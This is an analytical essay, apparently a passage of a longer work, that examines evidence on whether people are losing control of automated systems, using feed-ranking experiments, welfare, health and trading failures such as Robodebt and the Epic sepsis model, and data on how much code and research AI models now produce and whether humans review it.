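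This supports his argument less than it seems to. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year but can predict fairly well how many will. Likewise, a company might be unable to predict how any single post will do but still foresee that a certain kind of post will do well under a new rule. Narayanan himself says that recommenders are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate. Most of the harms people worry about are aggregate ones, so whether companies foresaw those matters more than whether they could predict how a single post would do.

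### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a metric it called "meaningful social interactions". Facebook said it wanted to show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from media outlets and brands. The formula counted one reshare as 30 likes. Narayanan presumes that engineers weighted reshares so heavily in order to find posts that might go viral and promote them.

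At this point Facebook could set the feed's goal, in that it could write any formula it liked. But it could only count likes, reactions, comments and reshares, which don't measure whether an interaction meant anything to the people involved, so the formula was only a stand-in for the goal.

The company's foresight was worse. In 2019 staff realised that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage and division were gaining reach, roughly the opposite of what Facebook had announced. Frances Haugen later made this a central point of her testimony. Staff found the problem by inspecting the feed's behaviour, without having to decode a neural network, but only after the change had reached the public.

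In 2020, Facebook easily corrected the rule by sharply cutting the weight for reshares. But it left the weight for comments high, so comments now mattered far more than anything else. Divisive posts reliably attract comments, and a former social media producer for Fox News said the network had posted them on purpose for this reason. Narayanan thinks the fix may therefore have backfired, as the original change did. This is a reasonable guess, but the leaked documents he relies on contain little from after the first half of 2020, and nobody outside the company can check it. It is still unclear whether correcting the formula corrected its effect.

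In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users about which posts were good or bad for the world and trained models to predict their answers. Posts with higher reach were more likely to be "bad for the world". The first model it tried suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version. Because Facebook knew the effect this time and chose to weaken a working correction, I would not call that a loss of control, at least not by Facebook.

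Facebook could also have dropped the metric, or ranking altogether, at any time. It switched ranking off for some users in an experiment during the 2020 election, and they spent much less time on the platform. Narayanan doubts that a large platform could offer only chronological feeds and survive the competition. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

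Narayanan says engineers have little control over what their feeds do because of two principles. Facebook's engineers wanted to be neutral between kinds of content, except material that broke or nearly broke the rules. They also assumed that the algorithm was the best way to determine what users wanted. These principles led them to leave most decisions to the trained model and keep control of only a few numbers, though they could have kept more.

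This case doesn't fit very neatly with the critics' third premise, that people can't control what they can't inspect. Nobody had forecast how publishers and users would respond to a short formula that Facebook's staff could read. Opacity wasn't the main obstacle to foresight, so a complete explanation of the network's internal computation would probably not have helped much.

### What A/B tests can miss

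Platforms usually find out what a change does by A/B testing it. These tests work well for effects that appear quickly in individual users, and less well for slow ones. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. It learned this because it kept the test running, which companies do only for a few important decisions. They make many other changes, and without a long test they can't tell which one caused a user to leave six months later.

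An A/B test also assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. If a new ranking rule makes politics nastier, it does so for everyone, including users who still have the old rule and people who have never used the app. The difference between the two groups might then be zero even though the harm is large. Narayanan concludes that A/B tests can't measure such harms even in theory. That is true of tests that randomise individual users, but a company could measure some of the harm by changing the feed for whole regions and comparing them with regions that keep the old one.

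Academic experiments have the same limitation. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else goes on writing the same posts. So researchers learn something about how a feed affects its readers, but very little about how it affects politicians and publishers.

### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranked feed gave people what they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about every tweet.

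Researchers usually report differences like these in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. The 2023 preprint of the same study gives these results for the ranked tweets compared with the chronological ones:

| | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
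| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So the feed was meeting its objective, but the political content it showed was not what users said they wanted.

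Milli and colleagues registered five hypotheses for their study in advance, and four held up, including the ones about emotional, partisan and hostile tweets. For the fifth, they expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, since companies test their feeds for whether users come back, but readers reported more of every emotion, including anger. Specialists in 2023 could therefore predict most of the pattern, but they had years of research that Facebook's engineers did not have in 2018.

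They then built a feed from each user's ten favourites among the roughly twenty tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A company that chose tweets this way might therefore make its feed calmer but more one-sided. When a user wanted several tweets equally, favouring those without hostility largely avoided this problem, at least in this small pool.

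An August 2026 paper, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, proposes a loop that could produce some of this. It reports that X's feed amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats reply to such posts to argue, and that the algorithm counts the replies as interest and shows them more posts of the same kind. This is plausible for a feed that weights replies heavily, but the paper says that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally.

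### Whether feeds change political opinions

A feed can select angrier posts without changing what people believe, and the largest early experiments found no sign of such a change. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one and followed them for up to three months.

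Guess and colleagues report that the change led users to spend substantially less time on both platforms and to see more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party) did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* notes that other experiments from the same collaboration, which reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either.

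However, Facebook was not running its usual feed at the time. Around the election it took dozens of measures to demote content, according to a draft report for the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that these emergency measures overlapped with the experiment and reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. The objection most weakens the finding that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content, because the ranked feed may have contained unusually little of it. It also makes the null result on attitudes harder to generalise, but it is not evidence that an ordinary ranked feed would have changed attitudes.

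If the measures worked as Bagchi and colleagues believe, Meta could make its feed noticeably cleaner at short notice when it wanted to.

A more basic problem with the 2020 experiment is that it only switched ranking off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, switched it both off and on. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people finished it. About three quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so some people switched in each direction and others kept the feed they already had.

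| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of chosen policy priorities that match Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
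| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranked feed on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed resembled those who had used it all along. The comparison across the middle of the table is only suggestive, because people who choose a chronological feed tend to be older, whiter and better educated. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change in either direction.

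Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. X's ranked feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Ranking boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and still saw those activists when they later looked at a chronological feed. This would also explain the null result at Meta, whose users had spent years choosing accounts to follow on a ranked feed before the experiment started.

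I find this explanation convincing but not yet firmly established. Only about 1,200 people were in the half of the experiment where effects appeared, and those who had chosen a chronological feed may have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways. The shifts were also modest, at 0.08 to 0.12 SD on the combined measures, and Democrats' views hardly changed. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects are small by convention but appeared after just seven weeks. It is unclear whether they would grow over several years or level off, as the table may indicate.

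It is also unclear whether anyone at X intended the tilt. An earlier study found that the ranked feed already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. This suggests the tilt is a side effect of engagement ranking rather than an owner's decision, but it doesn't rule out later decisions. X has not published the scoring weights, which might settle the matter.

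The asymmetry matters more to the wider argument than the direction of the effect. Withdrawing the software worked technically but didn't restore the earlier state of affairs. This gives some support to premise 5, that control will be hard to take back, though the evidence comes from one platform over one summer.

### Changing a feed from outside

Until recently, testing a different ranking rule on a real feed generally required the platform's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (CSMaP, 2025) notes that companies rarely give it. A team led by Tiziano Piccardi, then at Stanford, avoided the need for it by using a browser extension that intercepts a user's X feed and reorders it before it appears on the screen. *Science* published their results in November 2025. The figures here are from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure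 to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024).

The extension sent each political post to a language model, which checked it for eight things, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments side by side in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. In one, 727 people had either a normal feed or one with the hostile posts pushed far down. In the other, 529 people had either a normal feed or one with extra hostile posts mixed in. Each experiment lasted ten days, starting with a three-day baseline with no reordering.

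Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The extension only changed the order of posts and removed none (Stanford University, 2025). The researchers estimate that a shift of this size matches about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes.

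That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, since two degrees on a hundred-degree scale is a small change. Both intervals also come close to zero, and nobody yet knows whether the change lasts. Participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but that difference had gone by the final survey. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be an odd coincidence if the feeds had no effect. 74% of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience of X, so they were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

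The extension cut exposure to one kind of post by 91%, whereas switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once. Some of those changes may cancel out, which could explain why the seven-week X experiment, unlike the extension study, found no change in affective polarisation.

Piccardi and colleagues suggest that a platform could adopt such a rule at little commercial cost, because they found no significant drop in engagement. I am less sure, because people liked 4.15% of posts in the calmer feed and 4.96% in the control group, a difference of about a sixth. The sample was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance. A company whose engineers celebrate a gain of half a percent would want a much larger test before it believed that the change wouldn't hurt its business, and Facebook's experience with its "bad for the world" model suggests that it might.

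Defenders of the platforms can fairly say that feeds are measurable and adjustable. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, got many misleading thumbnails, and switched to ranking by viewing time. Facebook found its problem with reshares within about two years and reduced the ranking weight responsible. Researchers studying Meta's platforms and X did not find some of the feared effects, such as ranked feeds driving people to hate the other party.

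Critics can reply that in each of those corrections the public was the test group, and the company found the effect only after it had spread. Critics have the stronger case on foresight, while defenders have the stronger case on correction, provided that correction means changing the ranking rule. There is much less evidence that companies have checked whether a change undid the harm, and the X experiment gives reason to doubt that it always would.

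Martin Saveski, a member of the extension's team, told Scientific American that only the platforms had previously had the power to shape these algorithms and that the tool "gives that power to independent researchers." The extension gives researchers a small part of that power. It works only for volunteers who use X in a desktop browser, it can only reorder posts that X has already sent to someone in the study, and X still controls the feed for everyone else.

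## What went wrong when governments, hospitals and markets relied on automated decisions?

Outside social media, automated decisions can stop a family's income, send a patient home or move share prices across a whole market. Premise 1, that consequential decisions pass through such systems, is therefore easy to support. It is harder to say how the famous failures bear on the rest of the argument, because some of those that critics often cite as black-box disasters involved simple arithmetic. The cause of each failure therefore matters: the system may have been too complex to follow, someone may have kept it secret, or the institution running it may have ignored people who had already seen the problem.

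### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients that they had been overpaid and had to repay the money. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used income averaging. The agency took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights of that period.

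Suppose that someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and draws benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The person declares all of this correctly. Averaging gives

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. Suppose also (these rates are invented too) that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$200, so the system finds an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and raises a debt of A$5,200. The true debt is zero.

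Averaging is harmless for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people who need benefits have incomes that vary. An expert who reported to the later inquiry wrote in Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), explains that officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. When the records didn't match, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax figure as proof unless the recipient could disprove it, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep their payslips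 for six months.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could expect averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017 it had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Recipients could not see how Robodebt had calculated their debts because the notices did not explain it, though one extra paragraph would have been enough.

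The officials in charge were warned repeatedly. In 2014 government lawyers advised that the law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention income averaging and falsely claimed that the way income was assessed would not change. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove that the money was owed. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm sent a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, but nobody had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its top legal adviser had rejected the method and when it was about to lose a court case.

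The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the number of people affected at more than 440,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it at more than 500,000. The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring the total cost of repayment and compensation to about A$2.4 billion.

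In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies. The investigation cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

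Robodebt is good evidence for premise 1 and almost none for premise 2. It also counts against premise 4, because ministers and officials kept full control. They set the goal, lawyers had told them what would happen, and they were able to stop the scheme when they finally decided to. Automation still mattered, because it removed the compliance officers who used to check each file and would have noticed that a debt made no sense. If the department had needed to pay staff to process each debt by hand, it would have made far fewer of these mistakes.

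### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the Dutch tax authority used to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

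The official saw that the score was high but not why, and parents were told even less. An official with a heavy workload and a score that comes without reasons is especially prone to automation bias, because there is no reasoning to question.

Part of the model was easy to understand, however. Amnesty's researchers found that it used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a category, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. Someone had chosen that input, and anyone with the list of inputs could have objected to it without knowing how the model combined them. The model was given nationality directly, whereas Netflix's may have inferred something like race from other data.

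Most of the harm from a flag came from what officials did next. They could stop payments and demand years of paperwork. The authority read the law to mean that parents who could not account for a small part of their costs could lose the allowance for the entire year, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. These parents could owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Several of the worst cases began without the model, when investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud and cut off all the families who used it.

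Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate share from ethnic minorities. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Three years later, the national privacy watchdog warned that agencies were still widely using ill-considered, discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed", according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

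The model's opacity probably made the injustice harder to notice and contest. But even if the score had been fully transparent, a parent with a missing receipt would still have faced ruin under the same recovery rules.

### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied a widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

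The score did not use race. It took a patient's past insurance claims and predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. On average they do. But at the same level of illness, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white ones, partly because they had more trouble getting care. So the score was roughly fair as a prediction of cost and badly skewed as a measure of need:

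E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, white]

E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, white]

E[cost | score, Black] means the average cost of Black patients with a given score, and the other terms are defined the same way. At the programme's cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that a rule selecting equally sick patients would have raised the Black share of those automatically considered from 17.7% to 46.5%.

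The researchers found the racial bias without examining the model's internal workings. They knew its objective and could compare its scores with blood tests, diagnoses and bills. They also trained their own models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company behind the score repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which cut the bias by 84%.

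This is one of the best cases for the defenders' view that testing can stand in for understanding, because inspecting the objective and the behaviour was enough to find the fault, and changing the objective removed most of it. It is less reassuring about who does the testing. By industry estimates, tools of this type were used on about 200 million people a year in the United States. The vendor could have run the same comparison at any time, but it was an outside team that noticed the problem, and only because a hospital had let it see data that vendors rarely share.

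### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, also sold them a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually judge such models by their AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documentation.

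In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63. The researchers used an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Stays |
| --- | --- |
| Alerts | 6,971 |
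| Alerts for patients who had sepsis | 843 |
| Patients with sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |
| Alerts for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics | 183 |

The last row matters most, because an alert about a patient who is already getting treatment adds little. Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to their hospital. The objection has some merit, and results do vary a lot between hospitals and methods. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations. But a hospital that bought the model based on Epic's figures had no way to know where in that range its own results would fall.

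One of the model's inputs probably explains the low end. The model took into account whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. When another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the sepsis, the AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47.

None of these failures required a model too complex to understand. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, roughly equivalent to a single unit of a neural network that outputs a probability. A statistician with the full list of inputs and weights could have spotted the antibiotics problem in an afternoon. But Epic treated the model as proprietary, and many hospitals used it without testing it on their own patients.

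Epic has since replaced the first version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, a large improvement. Most alerts were still false alarms, which can happen even with a good model when a condition is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model catches 40 of them but also flags a tenth of the patients without sepsis, it raises 135 alerts, 95 of them false. The researchers advise hospitals to validate the model locally before relying on it, which hospitals could also have done with version 1.

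### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Complexity is a much more plausible cause of the flash crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, took almost five months to publish an explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

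According to that report, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them, largely to one another.

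The two kinds of program interacted badly. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the selling program would offer about 9,000 in the next. If the fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 200,000, the program would offer 18,000, although no new long-term buyer had arrived. High volume seemed to show that the market could absorb more selling, when it was a sign that the market could not. In one 14-second stretch, the fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

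The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

Each firm could read its own program, and the 9% rule is simpler than Facebook's old feed formula. But no one had a description of what all the programs would do together, and investigators had to gather records from many firms and exchanges to attempt one. Even then the explanation was incomplete. The 2010 report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about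 how much his orders contributed.

Although people could not foresee the flash crash, a crude pause in trading was enough to stop it. Regulators have since required similar pauses for individual shares and a common record of orders across exchanges. The pauses have side effects. On 24 August 2015 they were triggered nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

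### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Australia has had two more failures in public services since Robodebt, the first involving payments to job seekers. A 2022 law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off someone who had missed a required activity, but nobody added that step to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports the Ombudsman's findings of August 2025. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

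People had wrongly assumed that the part of the department that drafted the law also knew how the system worked. The department has begun a legal review, partly to find out what it has automated. This is close to what Weizenbaum feared in 1972, that an agency would act by rules that no one on its staff knew in full.

The other case is home care for older Australians. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then picks one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. The government removed assessors' power to override the result, against expert advice, because it wanted consistent decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The algorithm's scores are based on experts' estimates of how much support people need, and there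 is no public evidence that anyone has checked them against the care people later needed.

In October 2026 the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the health department's implementation of the aged care assessment tool had been unreasonable. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he said the department might still not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* says his report called the tool a technological black box because the public had no meaningful explanation of how it turned answers into results. His report also found that the department had not carried out the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on transparency, including one that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

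But the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, meaning that people wrote its rules, so its opacity comes from secrecy. The department published some of the rules on 6 October. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically right, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* points out, so it is still unclear how often assessors would have done better. The government has promised an independent review for the first half of 2027 and expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since joined the call for a human override.

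An assessor who can see that a result is wrong but is not allowed to change it has lost some real control. However, legislators and officials took that control away, and they could restore it with an amendment. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member and one of the early legal critics of Robodebt, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures. The aged care case fits his argument rather well.

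Evidence from insurance, hiring and credit is thinner, because much of it comes from lawsuits that have not reached a verdict:

- **Insurance.** Families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a prediction tool called nH Predict to end payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed their contract claims to proceed. The company says the tool does not make coverage decisions.
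- **Hiring.** Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, alleging that it discriminated against him and others. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the claims about age go forward as a nationwide collective action. Workday denies the allegations.
- **Credit.** In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the attorney general of Massachusetts. She alleged that its model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, to the disadvantage of Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects.

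The two court orders did not decide whether the software did what the plaintiffs claim, and the settlement did not establish that the allegations against Earnest are true. If they are, the case resembles the Dutch one and the health score, because people could read the input or target but nobody had checked how using it affected different groups.

### Sorting the cases by cause

A practical way to sort the cases is to ask what would have prevented most of the harm.

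| Case | Main cause | What would probably have prevented most of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | An institution that would not listen | Acting on the legal advice of 2014 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Harsh recovery rules, made worse by secrecy and an opaque score | Proportionate repayment rules and reasons for each flag |
| Health risk score | A badly chosen objective | Comparing scores with patients' health before selling them |
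| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Secrecy and a lack of local testing | Published inputs and a trial at each hospital |
| Flash crash | Complexity, in the interaction of many programs | A price limit on the selling program, or earlier pauses |
| Job seekers' payments | An agency that had lost track of its own software | Checking the code against the new law |
| Aged care funding | Secrecy and a ban on overrides | Published rules and an assessor who can correct the result |

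Complexity was the main problem only in the flash crash, though it was part of the problem with the Dutch model. In the other cases, somebody understood the calculation or could have understood it within days.

Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that machines have become incomprehensible. But the table offers defenders only limited reassurance, because its cases are a biased sample. Investigators could reconstruct these failures because most of the systems were simple, and a court can strike down a method that a judge can follow. If a large neural network wrongly refused one applicant in fifty, for reasons spread across billions of weights, the errors might never form a pattern clear enough for anyone to complain about.

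## Do people still check the work they give to language models and AI agents?

The welfare, hospital and trading systems that failed each did one narrow job. Large language models write software, answer medical questions and draft personal messages, and as agents they carry out whole projects. People keep control of this work mainly by reading the result before they use it, so their protection depends on whether they actually do.

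### How much work people hand over

The companies that build the models report the highest shares of AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its language model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

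In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

These figures can't be compared directly. Shares of code measure the amount of text, and AI tools can produce a lot of it. Anthropic concedes that its typical engineer's eightfold rise in lines merged per day almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 26% is a share of tasks. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the human to understand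 the work.

Anthropic also used Claude to produce the 26% figure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into types. Claude then studied how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated each type was. A grader with a constant bias would still have detected a rise this steep, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether the true figure is 15% or 35%.

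METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also accepted that the company had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

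AI writes a smaller share of code outside the AI laboratories. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes 4.5% of public commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic classed just over half of conversations on its Claude.ai website as collaborative. When companies connect Claude to their own software, most use is automated.

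Premise 1 is that consequential decisions pass through AI systems, but writing code is not always a decision. Anthropic's staff still choose which problems to work on, and the company says Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out. But a large program contains thousands of small choices that no one specified in advance, and if nobody reads the code, the model has in effect made them.

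### Code review at one company

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague can read and comment on before it becomes part of the main program. Companies keep records of these reviews, so software is one of the few fields where researchers can see whether people check the work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and the researchers advise reading their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

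The company reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. The researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI in their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month.

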